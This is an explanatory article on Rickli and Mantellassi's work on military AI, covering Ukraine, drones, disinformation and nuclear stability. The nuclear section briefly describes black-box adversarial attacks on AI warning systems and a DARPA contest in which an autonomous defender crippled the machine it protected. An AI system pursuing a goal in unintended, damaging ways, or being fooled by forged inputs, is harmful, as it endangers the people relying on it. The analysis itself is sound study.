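# Rickli and Mantellassi on military uses of AI and international security

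## The chapter, its authors and its reception

Military artificial intelligence is software that performs tasks for armed forces that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone footage, translating intercepted radio traffic, or steering a weapon after its operator has lost contact with it. Strategists disagree about how far such software will change war and whether it makes war between major powers, including nuclear war, more likely. Jean-Marc Rickli and Federico Mantellassi's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare: Military Uses of AI and Their International Security Implications* surveys what armed forces do with AI and how this affects relations between states. Routledge published it in April 2023 as the opening chapter of Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*.

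### The authors

Both authors worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) when the book came out. The centre is an international foundation that runs courses for leaders, hosts dialogue and publishes policy research. The Swiss government supports it and 54 member states govern it.

Rickli heads Global and Emerging Risks at GCSP. He earned his doctorate in international relations at Oxford, then was an assistant professor at King's College London and Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi. GCSP's profile, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, also lists him as the centre's representative at the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, where governments discuss whether and how to regulate them. He therefore writes about military AI partly as a participant in the diplomacy around it.

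His best-known book is *Surrogate Warfare* (2019), written with Andreas Krieg, and its central idea matters for how he approaches AI. Rickli and Mantellassi (2024), in *The War in Ukraine*, describe surrogacy as handing some of the burdens of fighting to individuals, non-state groups and, increasingly, technologies. The patron gains distance and deniability but loses some control over what the surrogate does, above all over escalation. On that account, a weapon that chooses its own targets is a surrogate, like a militia or a volunteer hacking group, and a commander who uses one faces the same trade-off.

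Mantellassi joined GCSP in 2018 and was a research and project officer there when the chapter appeared. He studied at Leiden and at King's College London, where he took a master's degree in intelligence and international security. He was still at GCSP when *The War in Ukraine* came out in April 2024. He is now a researcher in the Security and Technology Programme of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He works on the security risks and opportunities of new technologies, according to UNIDIR's *Federico Mantellassi*.

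The chapter is one of several works on which Rickli and Mantellassi have collaborated. In 2022 they published an article on teams of humans and machines in air forces, and in August 2023 they contributed to a policy brief on cognitive warfare, the attempt to influence how an adversary's population thinks. Their paper on Ukraine followed in April 2024.

### The Routledge volume

*The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* has 284 pages, with an introduction and ten chapters. Its editors, Raska and Bitzinger, both work on military change at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. In their introduction, they ask how selected armies plan to bring AI into their modernisation programmes, what strategic effect military AI has, and which factors speed or slow its adoption.

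The first three chapters are general. After Rickli and Mantellassi's survey, Tate Nurkin writes on the governance of technology and national security risks since the COVID-19 pandemic, and Cansu Canca on putting an AI ethics framework into practice. The remaining seven deal with particular countries or regions:

- Simona Soare on why regional approaches to military AI in Europe lag behind
- Zoe Stanley-Lockman on whether the United States can draw a competitive advantage from ethical governance
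- Qi Haotian on the development of AI in China
- Vadim Kozyulin on Russia's national AI strategy, and Samuel Bendett on the Russian military's own projects
- Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi on Japan and South Korea
- Kate Devitt and Damian Copeland on Australia

The Russian chapters illustrate the approach. Bendett (2023), in *Military AI Developments in Russia*, begins by observing that AI became central to Russian military thinking over the previous decade, and that public discussion grew after Russia adopted a national strategy in 2019. The study covers one country's plans and institutions. It can show what a government wants from AI and how it organises itself to get it, but a general claim about AI and war also needs evidence from elsewhere.

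The editors' question about strategic effect is therefore the one Rickli and Mantellassi most need to answer. The book's choice of countries also limits what readers can check against their survey. It has no chapter on Israel, Turkey, India or Ukraine, although Rickli and Mantellassi have since made Ukraine the main test case for military AI in their writing.

### The question of a military revolution

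Rickli and Mantellassi begin by calling AI the defining technology of this generation. They cite an estimated market value of US$100 billion by 2025 and remarks by heads of state who have linked AI to world domination, and they observe that AI has already begun to enter the military. They then ask whether AI could bring about the next military revolution, the question that sets up their survey. The market figure and the political remarks explain why governments care about AI, but they are not evidence that it changes the outcome of battles.

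For the debate, Rickli and Mantellassi refer to "The Sixth RMA Wave", a 2021 article by Raska, one of the book's two editors. RMA stands for revolution in military affairs, a disruptive change in warfare that requires new concepts and organisation as well as new technology. The usual illustration is German armoured warfare in 1940. France and Britain also had aircraft and radios, and together they had more tanks than Germany. Much of the German advantage came from grouping these weapons in fast formations whose commanders were free to exploit a breakthrough. By this standard, the use of AI on a battlefield is part of a revolution only if armies have also reorganised around it and are fighting differently as a result.

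In their 2024 paper, Rickli and Mantellassi adopt Raska's definition of a military revolution, which covers "disruptive or significant" change. These are quite different thresholds. Most observers could agree that AI will bring significant change to targeting or intelligence work, but far fewer would accept that existing ways of fighting are about to become obsolete. Two analysts can therefore agree on every fact about a new system and still disagree about whether it is part of a revolution.

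The argument is also older than the current interest in AI. Scholars have announced and disputed several such revolutions since the 1990s, when digital technology began to spread quickly. Rickli and Mantellassi quote T.K. Adams's prediction that direct human participation in tactical warfare would become rare. They contrast such predictions with the view of the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argued in 1998 that warfare in the 21st century would mainly continue a century-long trend in which skill at managing complexity matters increasingly. In Biddle's view, a new weapon adds to the complexity, and the army that manages it best gains the advantage.

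Raska and Bitzinger think the AI wave may break with this pattern. As Rickli and Mantellassi summarise their case, three developments are now combining: rapid advances in AI, the growing military importance of dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military applications), and renewed competition between great powers. This is a reason to expect faster change than before, but whether the change amounts to a revolution still depends on how armies use the technology.

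### Weapons, stability and retaliation

The security half of the subject depends on a few terms that writers on AI often use loosely.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. A homing missile fired at a particular tank is not autonomous in this sense, because the soldier has chosen the target, even though the missile steers itself. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone also chooses the target. If the drone loses its radio link and its software then searches for a vehicle and attacks it, the drone has acted as an autonomous weapon, although a person launched it. The same drone can therefore be an autonomous weapon or not, depending on its software and on how its operators use it that day. This is one reason outsiders struggle to verify claims about autonomy, a difficulty that Rickli and Mantellassi acknowledge in their work on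 Ukraine.

In a 2019 essay on AI and nuclear risk, Rickli defined strategic stability as a state of affairs in which nuclear powers have no incentive to strike first or to build up their forces. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, two states might have no reason to attack each other in a crisis but still compete to build more missiles.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, usually maintains both conditions. Suppose a state keeps 100 nuclear missiles on mobile launchers and an attacker destroys 95 of them. The remaining five can still destroy five cities. A government that expects this outcome has little to gain from attacking, and the defender has little reason to fire early for fear of losing its weapons. States therefore hide part of their arsenal on submarines or mobile launchers.

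The reasoning changes if the attacker believes it can find and destroy nearly all the hidden weapons. The defender may then feel pressure to launch before it loses them, or to build many more so that some survive. A government that wrongly believes its submarines can now be found may behave in the same dangerous way as one whose submarines really can be.

AI could disturb this arrangement by helping to find hidden forces such as submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, lists other dangers that do not depend on finding them: miscalculation by machines, accidents, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the bypassing of points at which a human could stop an escalation. The roundtable's introduction adds that the relationship between AI and stability may shift as people gain experience with the systems.

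### How much of the argument is public

Routledge sells the chapter as part of the book, and the free preview ends within the opening paragraph, just as Rickli and Mantellassi turn to autonomous weapons. GCSP's notice of *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* (2023), dated 13 April, names the two authors but gives the publisher's description of the whole book instead of an abstract. Only their starting question and their reasons for asking it are therefore public in their own words.

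In their later Ukraine paper, Rickli and Mantellassi attribute two classifications to the chapter. The first divides experts into enthusiasts, pragmatists and deniers, according to how much change they expect from AI. The second divides AI's military functions into analytical enabler (processing data), disruptor (producing and spreading disinformation) and force multiplier (making weapons more autonomous).

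It is less certain that the chapter contains the detail Rickli and Mantellassi added in 2024. By then they could draw on two years of war in Ukraine and a year of rapid progress in generative AI, which produces text, images and video. When they explain how AI can serve disinformation, they cite their policy brief of August 2023, which came out after the chapter. The book appeared only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, so they almost certainly finished their text before language models of that strength were available. Their account of AI as a disruptor may have been considerably narrower in 2023 than in the Ukraine paper.

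The best evidence of the authors' thinking on nuclear stability, arms racing and the spread of weapons is in other publications, chiefly Rickli's 2019 essay, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and a 2026 paper by Rickli and Knappe on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Mantellassi wrote neither. They show positions that Rickli has held, and it would be a mistake to attribute those positions to the chapter as joint claims.

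### Reception

GCSP and RSIS launched the book publicly with a webinar on 12 June 2023, and RSIS later shared the recording. GCSP's programme, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, lists Raska, Bitzinger, Devitt, Bendett, Soare and Mantellassi as speakers and Rickli as moderator. It also lists a discussion of selected chapters, and Mantellassi's place on the panel suggests that these included the opening survey. All seven had edited or written for the book, so the webinar is little evidence of how independent specialists judged it.

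The publisher's page carries three endorsements of the whole book, chosen to help sell it. None discusses a specific claim by Rickli and Mantellassi. Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defence College comes closest to the chapter's subject, recommending the volume for "the general implications of AI in the world of defence" as well as for its country studies. His praise is of some interest because he is sceptical about military revolutions, having co-written a 2022 article arguing that drones have not revolutionised war. Chung Min Lee of the Carnegie Endowment calls the book a roadmap, and Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security values its coverage of different national approaches.

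Later notices also discuss the volume. Defence Finance Monitor (2025), in a newsletter on *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation*, summarises the book as an argument that AI is fundamentally disruptive. The chapter's opening is less definite and describes the prospect of a military revolution as still a matter of debate. Other writers on defence AI treat the volume as a comparative work that is useful for its country cases. Researchers have since taken the comparative approach much further. *The Very Long Game* (2024), edited by Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky, collects 25 national case studies in 603 pages. Hamilton and Hepworth reviewed it for the Australian Army's research centre.

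The chapter has had little visible reception. Its own authors have made the most substantial use of it, in their Ukraine paper, where they adopt its three functions of AI as headings and sort the evidence from the war under them. Independent scholars do not appear to have published any extended criticism or defence of the chapter. The serious objections to its claims come from the wider debate on military AI, where most of the critics were responding to other writers.

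## Does AI change how wars are fought and won?

Rickli and Mantellassi examined the war in Ukraine in 2024 and concluded that AI and drones had begun to change how armies fight, but that ammunition, armour, trained soldiers and logistics still mattered more in deciding who won. An army can use AI to find targets in minutes instead of hours, for example, and still lose ground because it has run out of shells.

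### Enthusiasts, pragmatists and deniers

In the same paper they repeat the chapter's division of expert opinion into three camps. Enthusiasts expect AI to change the character of war dramatically, from strategy down to small-unit tactics, and perhaps in time its nature. Strategists use "character" for the way people fight in a given period and "nature" for what they take to be constant, such as violence and the clash of human wills. Pragmatists expect a more limited change in character. Deniers think that the technical and organisational obstacles are too high, and that AI is too immature and unreliable for real combat. Rickli and Mantellassi cite only their own chapter for this and name nobody in any camp, so matching people to camps takes some judgement.

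Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, ranks the changes caused by the war in Ukraine among the biggest military revolutions ever, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). He also founded Perennial Autonomy, a start-up that has played a leading part in bringing AI to the Ukrainian front. He knows the technology well and stands to profit if governments share his view of it.

The best argument for enthusiasm is that AI could let an army fly more drones than it has pilots. A remotely piloted drone needs a trained pilot and a working radio link for the whole flight, so an army with 1,000 pilots can fly about 1,000 drones at once. If software can do the pilot's job, the limit becomes how many drones factories can build. Unlike most earlier weapons, which made each soldier more powerful, AI could take soldiers out of much of the fighting. Rickli and Mantellassi likewise see autonomy as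 the main difference between AI and other military technologies.

King (2023), in *AI At War*, describes a widespread expectation that AI will transform war as gunpowder, tanks, aircraft and the atomic bomb did. Raska, in *The AI Wave in Military Affairs*, is more guarded and sees the promise in AI combined with other technologies, including robotics, 3D printing, quantum computing and directed-energy weapons. If he is right, it will be hard to tell how much AI alone contributed.

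A pragmatist can accept that a new system works and still doubt that it will transform war, because the enemy responds to it. Biddle's 1998 argument about skill in managing complexity is an early version of this view. Robinson, whom Rickli and Mantellassi quote, applied similar reasoning to Ukraine in 2022 and found that new technologies "supplement and reinforce existing ways of waging war". Andrea Gilli likewise pointed out, in an article co-written that year, that drones had not ended close combat and worked well only when skilled people used them alongside conventional weapons.

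Few scholars would call themselves deniers. Lindsay (2023) makes the best case for that side in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, though in more careful terms than the label suggests. He argues that commercial AI succeeds because it operates in favourable institutional conditions that war may not offer. A delivery company works with agreed addresses, reliable maps, enforceable contracts and customers who want the parcel to arrive, whereas an army faces opponents who hide, jam its signals, feed it false information and change their methods once they see what it is doing. On this reasoning, AI should do well in orderly military tasks, such as ordering spare parts, and badly in combat.

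If AI systems performed reliably in battle under enemy pressure, that would be strong evidence against the deniers, but it would not settle the argument between enthusiasts and pragmatists, who disagree about what happens after both sides have the technology and have adapted to it.

### What AI does for an army

Rickli and Mantellassi's second classification sorts military AI into analytical enablers, disruptors and force multipliers. Note 83 of the Ukraine paper cites the chapter for the three names but not for the fuller explanations that follow them.

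As an analytical enabler, AI collects data, combines it and picks out what matters. This lets commanders move faster through the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act). For example, the Ukrainian artillery application GIS Arta receives a target's position from a drone, smartphone or rangefinder. It combines this with data from the artillery's own computers, works out which weapon is closest and most suitable, and sends it the order to fire.

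Rickli and Mantellassi write that GIS Arta cut the time between the call for fire and the shot almost tenfold. If the old procedure took 20 minutes, the new one would take about two. A lorry travelling at 30 km/h would move one kilometre in that time instead of ten, so a gun crew would have a far better chance of hitting it. The faster procedure also allows fewer guns, moving often, to hold their own against a larger force.

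It is less clear how much AI contributed to this. Conventional software can match a target with the nearest suitable gun, much as it sends a taxi to a passenger. Rickli and Mantellassi do not identify the step that depends on machine learning. Their source for the tenfold cut is a trade publication's article from June 2022, less than four months into the war.

DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system, maps the information that soldiers upload about Russian troops from drone footage, informants and other sources. Foreign companies supply other tools. Primer's software, for instance, translates intercepted Russian communications and highlights useful passages in a searchable database. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, has claimed that his firm is responsible for "most of the targeting" in Ukraine. Rickli and Mantellassi warn that this is difficult to verify,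 and Karp has a commercial interest in the claim.

AI acts as a force multiplier by giving weapons more autonomy. The Russian and Ukrainian armies are both moving in this direction because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and because they want to strike faster. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for 64 types of Russian military object, identify what it finds and attack it. Ukrainian forces have reportedly let it do so without human involvement when jamming prevented control, which would have made it an autonomous weapon system on those flights.

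The software covers 64 kinds of object, but Rickli and Mantellassi do not give its error rate. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that can recognise a T-72 tank cannot necessarily identify which side it belongs to. Their evidence that the drone has attacked by itself consists of two articles by one journalist, David Hambling, published four days apart in October 2023. They have even less evidence for Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and that, in a new version, can reportedly fly in swarms and find targets by itself. In 2024 they judged that true swarming, in which drones communicate and adjust their behaviour to one another, was not yet possible.

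As a disruptor, AI produces disinformation and helps it spread. A forger makes a deepfake by using a model trained on images and recordings of a person to generate a video of them saying something they never said. The forger then has to get people to watch and believe it. In March 2022, a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. (The Ukraine paper gives the year as 2023, but it cites a BBC report from 18 March 2022.) The video was of poor quality, and the Ukrainian authorities and public quickly exposed it.

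The second well-known case was more professional. In June 2023 hackers broke into Russian television and radio channels and broadcast a realistic fake of President Putin declaring martial law and calling for mass mobilisation. Rickli and Mantellassi attribute the operation to Ukraine. The hack was probably as important as the forgery, because Russians saw the speech on channels they already watched. Even so, they conclude that deepfakes and AI-assisted disinformation made little difference to the fighting. They forecast that generative AI would soon produce fakes indistinguishable from real footage, but the quality of a fake is only part of what makes propaganda work.

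### What the war in Ukraine showed by 2024

These examples show that armies are using AI for all three purposes. To judge how much AI helped, Rickli and Mantellassi looked at the conditions in which each side used its new technology. They found that the technology gave the greatest advantage against an unprepared enemy.

The Turkish-made TB2, a large armed drone, illustrates this. In the first weeks of the invasion, it helped Ukraine destroy Russian armoured units and air defences. Russian columns were driving in long files along main roads without enough infantry, air support or jamming to protect them. When the front became more static in the spring of 2022, Russia organised its air defences and shot down the same slow, low-flying drones, which were expensive to lose at US$2–10 million each.

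Ukraine's two counter-offensives differ in a similar way. In September 2022, Ukraine deceived Russia into moving many of its best units south, then attacked in the north and recaptured about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv. In June 2023, Ukraine attacked this time with Western tanks, against trenches and dense minefields that Russia had spent months preparing. In the first two weeks, Ukraine lost up to 20% of the equipment it had committed, and the offensive largely failed.

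This comparison is suggestive, but too much changed between the two attacks to isolate the effect of technology. Russia had caught up in drones and jamming by 2023. Many of the Ukrainian soldiers were new to combat and had trained for only five weeks, and their commanders split them across three lines of attack. The result fits Rickli and Mantellassi's view that preparation and skill matter most. It also fits their narrower claim that a technological lead lasts only until the enemy adapts.

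Rickli and Mantellassi's most striking evidence of Russian adaptation is that Ukraine loses around 90% of its drones, which survive three to six flights on average. If the risk is the same on every flight, that average implies a loss rate of between 17% and 33% per flight, not 90%. The estimate comes from a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, on the period from February to July 2022, but Rickli and Mantellassi use it to describe the battlefield of 2024. By then many drones were single-use weapons that explode on impact, and for those a high loss rate is little evidence of whether they work.

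Rickli and Mantellassi's case that older weapons still dominated is better supported. Drone reconnaissance supplied 86% of the targets that Ukrainian forces identified, by one estimate, while artillery caused over 70% of casualties, by another. The estimates come from different studies, but together they suggest that drones were mainly making artillery more effective. At the peak of its offensive, Russia fired more than 60,000 shells a day and Ukraine at most about 7,000. When Ukraine ran short of ammunition in early 2024, it lost the town of Avdiivka, and drones could not make up for the shortage. The success rate of attacks with small first-person-view drones also varied from 10% to 80%, depending on the pilot's skill.

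The software also did less than its reputation suggested. Rickli and Mantellassi, citing Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, note that soldiers still entered much of the data by hand and could not act on it instantly. Commanders and front-line units often had different pictures of the same battle. Ukrainian forces with access to these systems still suffered chaotic withdrawals and fired on their own side. Rickli and Mantellassi write that for the 2023 offensive Ukraine needed more tanks, mine-clearing equipment and training time, "not more AI".

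The war at sea is harder to fit into this account. Ukraine had no operational navy, yet it used explosive sea drones and missiles to destroy a reported 40% of Russia's naval tonnage in the Black Sea and force part of the fleet to relocate. A cheap new technology thus had a strategically important effect against a major navy. Rickli and Mantellassi credit this success to commercial technology and inventive design. It is limited evidence about AI, since the sea drones carried a satellite antenna and cameras, the equipment a remote pilot needs.

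The finding about unprepared enemies is also hard to test, because if a drone succeeds, an analyst can always say afterwards that the defence must have been poor. To test the claim, someone would have to assess the defence before the attack, for example by counting its jammers, air-defence batteries and trained crews. Rickli and Mantellassi describe specific Russian failures, which makes their explanation of 2022 convincing, but they do not offer a measure that would let a planner predict where a new system will work.

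Rickli and Mantellassi acknowledge that a single, unfinished war supports only limited generalisations. The war in Ukraine is a land war in which neither side controls the air, and different technologies could be more useful in a naval war in the Pacific. The evidence is also one-sided, because manufacturers and officials publicise their successes while armies keep their failures secret.

### Whether the authors became more sceptical

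Rickli and Mantellassi's chapter is compatible with their later Ukraine paper, though the paper, with "reality check" in its subtitle, sounds less enthusiastic about AI. They open the chapter by calling AI the defining technology of this generation, but they leave unanswered there whether it brings a military revolution, and a technology can define a generation without deciding its wars.

Rickli and Mantellassi were pragmatists in 2024, by their own definitions. They wrote that the character of war was changing relatively slowly and that AI's role was still marginal in most cases. Unlike deniers, they believed they were seeing the very beginning of a trend, and they considered earlier predictions that armies would adopt AI well founded.

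Rickli and Mantellassi went further than many pragmatists on drones. They set out the argument that drones have not revolutionised war, but replied that a revolution was under way, though perhaps not the one scholars had expected. Its strength lay in drones that are small, cheap, numerous and hard to spot. This is hard to reconcile with their statement about slow change, unless they mean "revolution" in the weaker sense that Raska's definition allows.

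### What has happened since

The prediction that jamming would drive drones towards greater autonomy has held up well. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that both Russia and Ukraine now use AI-powered drones, and that AI is making them faster and more capable. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link", 2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming.

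UNN adds that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, likewise describes the two sides as racing towards full autonomy. Rickli and Mantellassi's 2024 judgement that the armies were "edging closer" to it therefore still seems about right. Some reports suggest greater autonomy. Martyshchenko's article for Radio Svoboda is headlined *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"). Yet a user it quotes describes software that spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square on the screen. That is a great help to a pilot, but it does not in itself show that the pilot has given up the decision to attack.

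Rickli and Mantellassi's description of AI as a sporadic presence with a marginal role is now out of date, at least for drones. Part of their assessment of Russia is also out of date, because Russia's use of AI in drones is no longer in serious doubt. The newer reporting does not overturn their finding that there was little sign of Russian AI in command and intelligence work. These reports show how far the technology has spread, but estimating its military value would also require measuring how many more targets an AI-guided drone hits than a piloted one, which they do not do.

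The war is also producing realistic data, which Lindsay's sceptical argument suggests should be scarce. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of video from the war. A model trained on this footage should recognise vehicles through smoke, mud and camouflage better than one trained on clean images. But the footage cannot show what the enemy will do next year to defeat the model, and this is where Lindsay's objection is strongest.

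The pragmatic judgement still holds for the outcome of the war, since neither army has turned AI into a decisive victory after almost five years. In late November 2026, Zelensky said that Ukraine was ready for a ceasefire along the current front line, which he called a very big compromise (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*). Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter that tracks the front, considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run its course, but records no Ukrainian territorial gains in the last week of November.

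AI can have a large effect on a war that remains a stalemate. If both sides gain the same advantage at about the same time, the front may stay where it is while the fighting along it changes greatly. Drones have already changed war by making it hard to gather troops for an attack without the enemy seeing them, which can prevent breakthroughs. Enthusiasts can fairly cite this as evidence of a revolution in how armies fight, but the claim that AI will decide who wins needs different evidence, such as one side breaking through a prepared defence because its software was better.

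Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, Kakissis reports. That would take AI beyond finding targets and steering drones into command, where Rickli and Mantellassi found that the human qualities of planning, deception and morale matter most.

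## Does military AI make nuclear war more likely?

In 2019 Rickli argued that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if no government lets a machine launch a nuclear weapon. AI could mislead or frighten leaders, who decide whether to fire based on what they believe about an incoming attack, the safety of their own weapons and their enemies' abilities. His critics mostly accept that this could happen, but some doubt that the technology will work well enough, and others doubt that leaders will react as he fears.

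In the public part of their 2023 chapter, Rickli and Mantellassi make no claim about whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely. The publisher's description mentions strategic stability only as one of the themes of the whole book. Rickli argued his own view in an essay for Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019).

### Advice that a commander cannot check

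Rickli's essay first discusses software that helps people make decisions. An "AI adviser" could combine satellite and radar readings, judge whether missiles are on their way and propose a response, all within a fraction of a second. But a machine-learning system reproduces any bias in its training examples, and its users usually cannot retrace how it reached an answer. An officer might therefore have to trust or reject a warning without knowing what produced it.

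According to Rickli, a country has about 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. Its leaders have less time than that to decide, because officers must first confirm the attack and an order must still reach the missile crews. Hypersonic missiles could shorten the time further, and neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less to begin with.

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later said he doubted the warning because the system was new and showed too few missiles for a sensible first strike, and because of a gut feeling. The case shows that a good decision can depend on knowledge that a person has and the warning system lacks. It is not evidence of how often AI would make mistakes, because the Soviet system did not use machine learning.

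Governments usually reply that people will stay in charge. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they will keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. Rickli largely accepts this reply, and considers a war started by a fully automated launch system unlikely because states want humans to make that decision. He thinks it far more likely that wrong information from an algorithm would lead to accidental escalation, and a promise of human control does not prevent that.

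Experimental evidence supports this concern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, describes a study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They gave some participants in a monitoring task an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. A laboratory task is much less serious than a nuclear alert, and training may reduce the effect, but the study shows that people can trust a machine too much while remaining formally in control.

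Horowitz points out that AI could also improve warning. For example, if software identified a launch in four minutes instead of ten, a president would gain six minutes to think. Horowitz also expects armed forces to be cautious, because they test their systems strictly and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons.

Such software would have to learn from simulations, however, because there are no large datasets from real nuclear attacks. Real attacks are also so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. A system that checked the skies once an hour and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would give one about every 14 months. The extra minutes would help only if people used them to question the alarm.

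### Forged data

The danger increases if an enemy can manipulate the software's inputs. Rickli describes "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker cannot look inside the target system but can train a model to imitate it, search that model for inputs that cause mistakes, and use those inputs against the real system. Small changes to an input can be enough. Zachary Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields* that stickers on a stop sign have fooled a self-driving car.

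An attack on a nuclear warning system would be much harder. The attacker would need to know a good deal about how a secret system behaves and then get false data into its sensors or networks. Few governments would want to convince a nuclear-armed enemy that it was under attack. The more likely attackers are a state trying to hide its own first strike, or a third party hoping to start a war between two others.

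Automated defences can also fail without an enemy forging anything. Rickli cites a 2016 hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which autonomous systems attacked one another and defended themselves. One stopped halfway through, and another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was supposed to protect. The programs were experimental, so the contest is weak evidence of failure rates in military systems, but it is a good example of a machine following a goal in a way its designers did not intend.

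### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Rickli expects AI to do the most harm in the short term by making it easier, or seem easier, to find the weapons a country would use to retaliate. He thinks nuclear deterrence became stable only when states put missiles on submarines, because an attacker could in theory destroy every bomber and missile silo but could not locate every submarine.

AI could help track submarines by combining many weak clues. A single underwater sensor may pick up a faint sound that could equally come from a fishing boat. Software could compare that sound with readings from hundreds of other sensors to detect a submarine and work out where it is heading, and an uncrewed vessel could then follow it. The US Navy was already testing an autonomous ship, Sea Hunter, when Rickli wrote, though he acknowledges that the technology for tracking submarines was not yet mature.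 On land, drones and satellites could look for the lorries that carry mobile missiles.

As an illustration, suppose that a country has four missile submarines at sea and that an attacker finds each one independently with probability p. The probability of finding all four is p⁴:

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all four |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | about 0.06 |
| 0.9 | about 0.66 |

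An attacker that has a 50% chance of finding each of four submarines will miss at least one in about 94% of attempts. Even with a 90% chance of finding each one, it will miss at least one about a third of the time. The attacker also has to destroy the submarines it finds. If it has a 90% chance of destroying each one it finds, its chance of eliminating all four falls from 66% to 43%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because submarines of the same class make similar noises and the attacker would probably use the same sensors and software against all of them. A method that finds one may well find the others. In the extreme case, the attacker finds either all four or none, and the probability of finding all four is p. If p = 0.1, that is one in ten instead of one in 10,000. Dependence can also favour the defender, because an attacker with few ships has fewer left to search with once some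 are following the first submarine.

The number of submarines at sea matters too. Britain has four missile submarines but may have only one on patrol, with the rest in port, where they are easy to find. Its ability to retaliate then depends on that one submarine staying hidden, which is less likely than at least one of four staying hidden.

Many experts doubt that p will become high. According to another essay in Boulanin's volume, the idea of "transparent" oceans is hotly debated. Horowitz gives physical reasons for doubt. Small underwater vehicles have little power, and communication is difficult under water, so a drone that finds a submarine may be unable to follow it or report its position. Even at the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must go through, an attacker would need better batteries and a huge number of sensors as well as better AI.

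On land, a launcher on a lorry travelling at 40 km/h can move ten kilometres in 15 minutes, so a missile aimed at its last known position will miss. The attacker would have to track nearly all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and keep updating them, while the defender did everything possible to hide them. Kallenborn makes a similar point about submarines, arguing that managing a vast sensor network and then hitting every target is much harder in practice than in theory.

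Horowitz adds that the risk would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers on average expected algorithms to take about 45 years to become capable of mathematical research. AI systems were already doing such research by 2026. Forecasts that rely on slow progress in software therefore deserve little confidence. Limits on batteries and underwater communication are better reasons to think submarines will remain hard to find.

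### Fear of a capability that may not exist

Rickli calls misperception the biggest challenge AI currently poses to nuclear deterrence, because a state may react to a capability its rival does not have. He draws on Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research organisation, who argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can actually do.

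AI is especially easy to misjudge. Satellite photographs can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how good its tracking software is. Deterrence also requires rivals to reassure each other, and Rickli wants the nuclear powers to communicate clearly and accurately about their AI. That is difficult because states have a reason to hide excellent tracking software and to boast if theirs is poor, and they can't easily prove they are telling the truth.

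Rickli's main example is Vladimir Putin's March 2018 speech, which described underwater drones that could cross oceans at extreme depths, many times faster than submarines. Putin said that nothing could withstand them. Sea trials of one such weapon, the nuclear-capable Poseidon, reportedly began that July, but their results remained a matter of speculation. The speech shows that a leader can exaggerate in ways outsiders can do little to check. It is weaker evidence for the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, because Putin said the drones would attack ships and coastal targets, and Americans who believed him could still have expected their own submarines to survive.

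An attacker's overconfidence may be more dangerous than a defender's fear. A state that wrongly believes it can find every enemy submarine might strike first and then suffer retaliation. Horowitz argues that armed forces often trust a technology too much at first, then too little, and only later judge it accurately. He considers the early period the riskiest, partly because leaders who believe that AI gives them better surveillance may take more chances in a crisis.

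### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. When defence is easier, a state has less to gain from striking first. RAND's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* lists a change in this balance as one way AI could increase instability, and says military doctrine and organisation are likely to influence the result.

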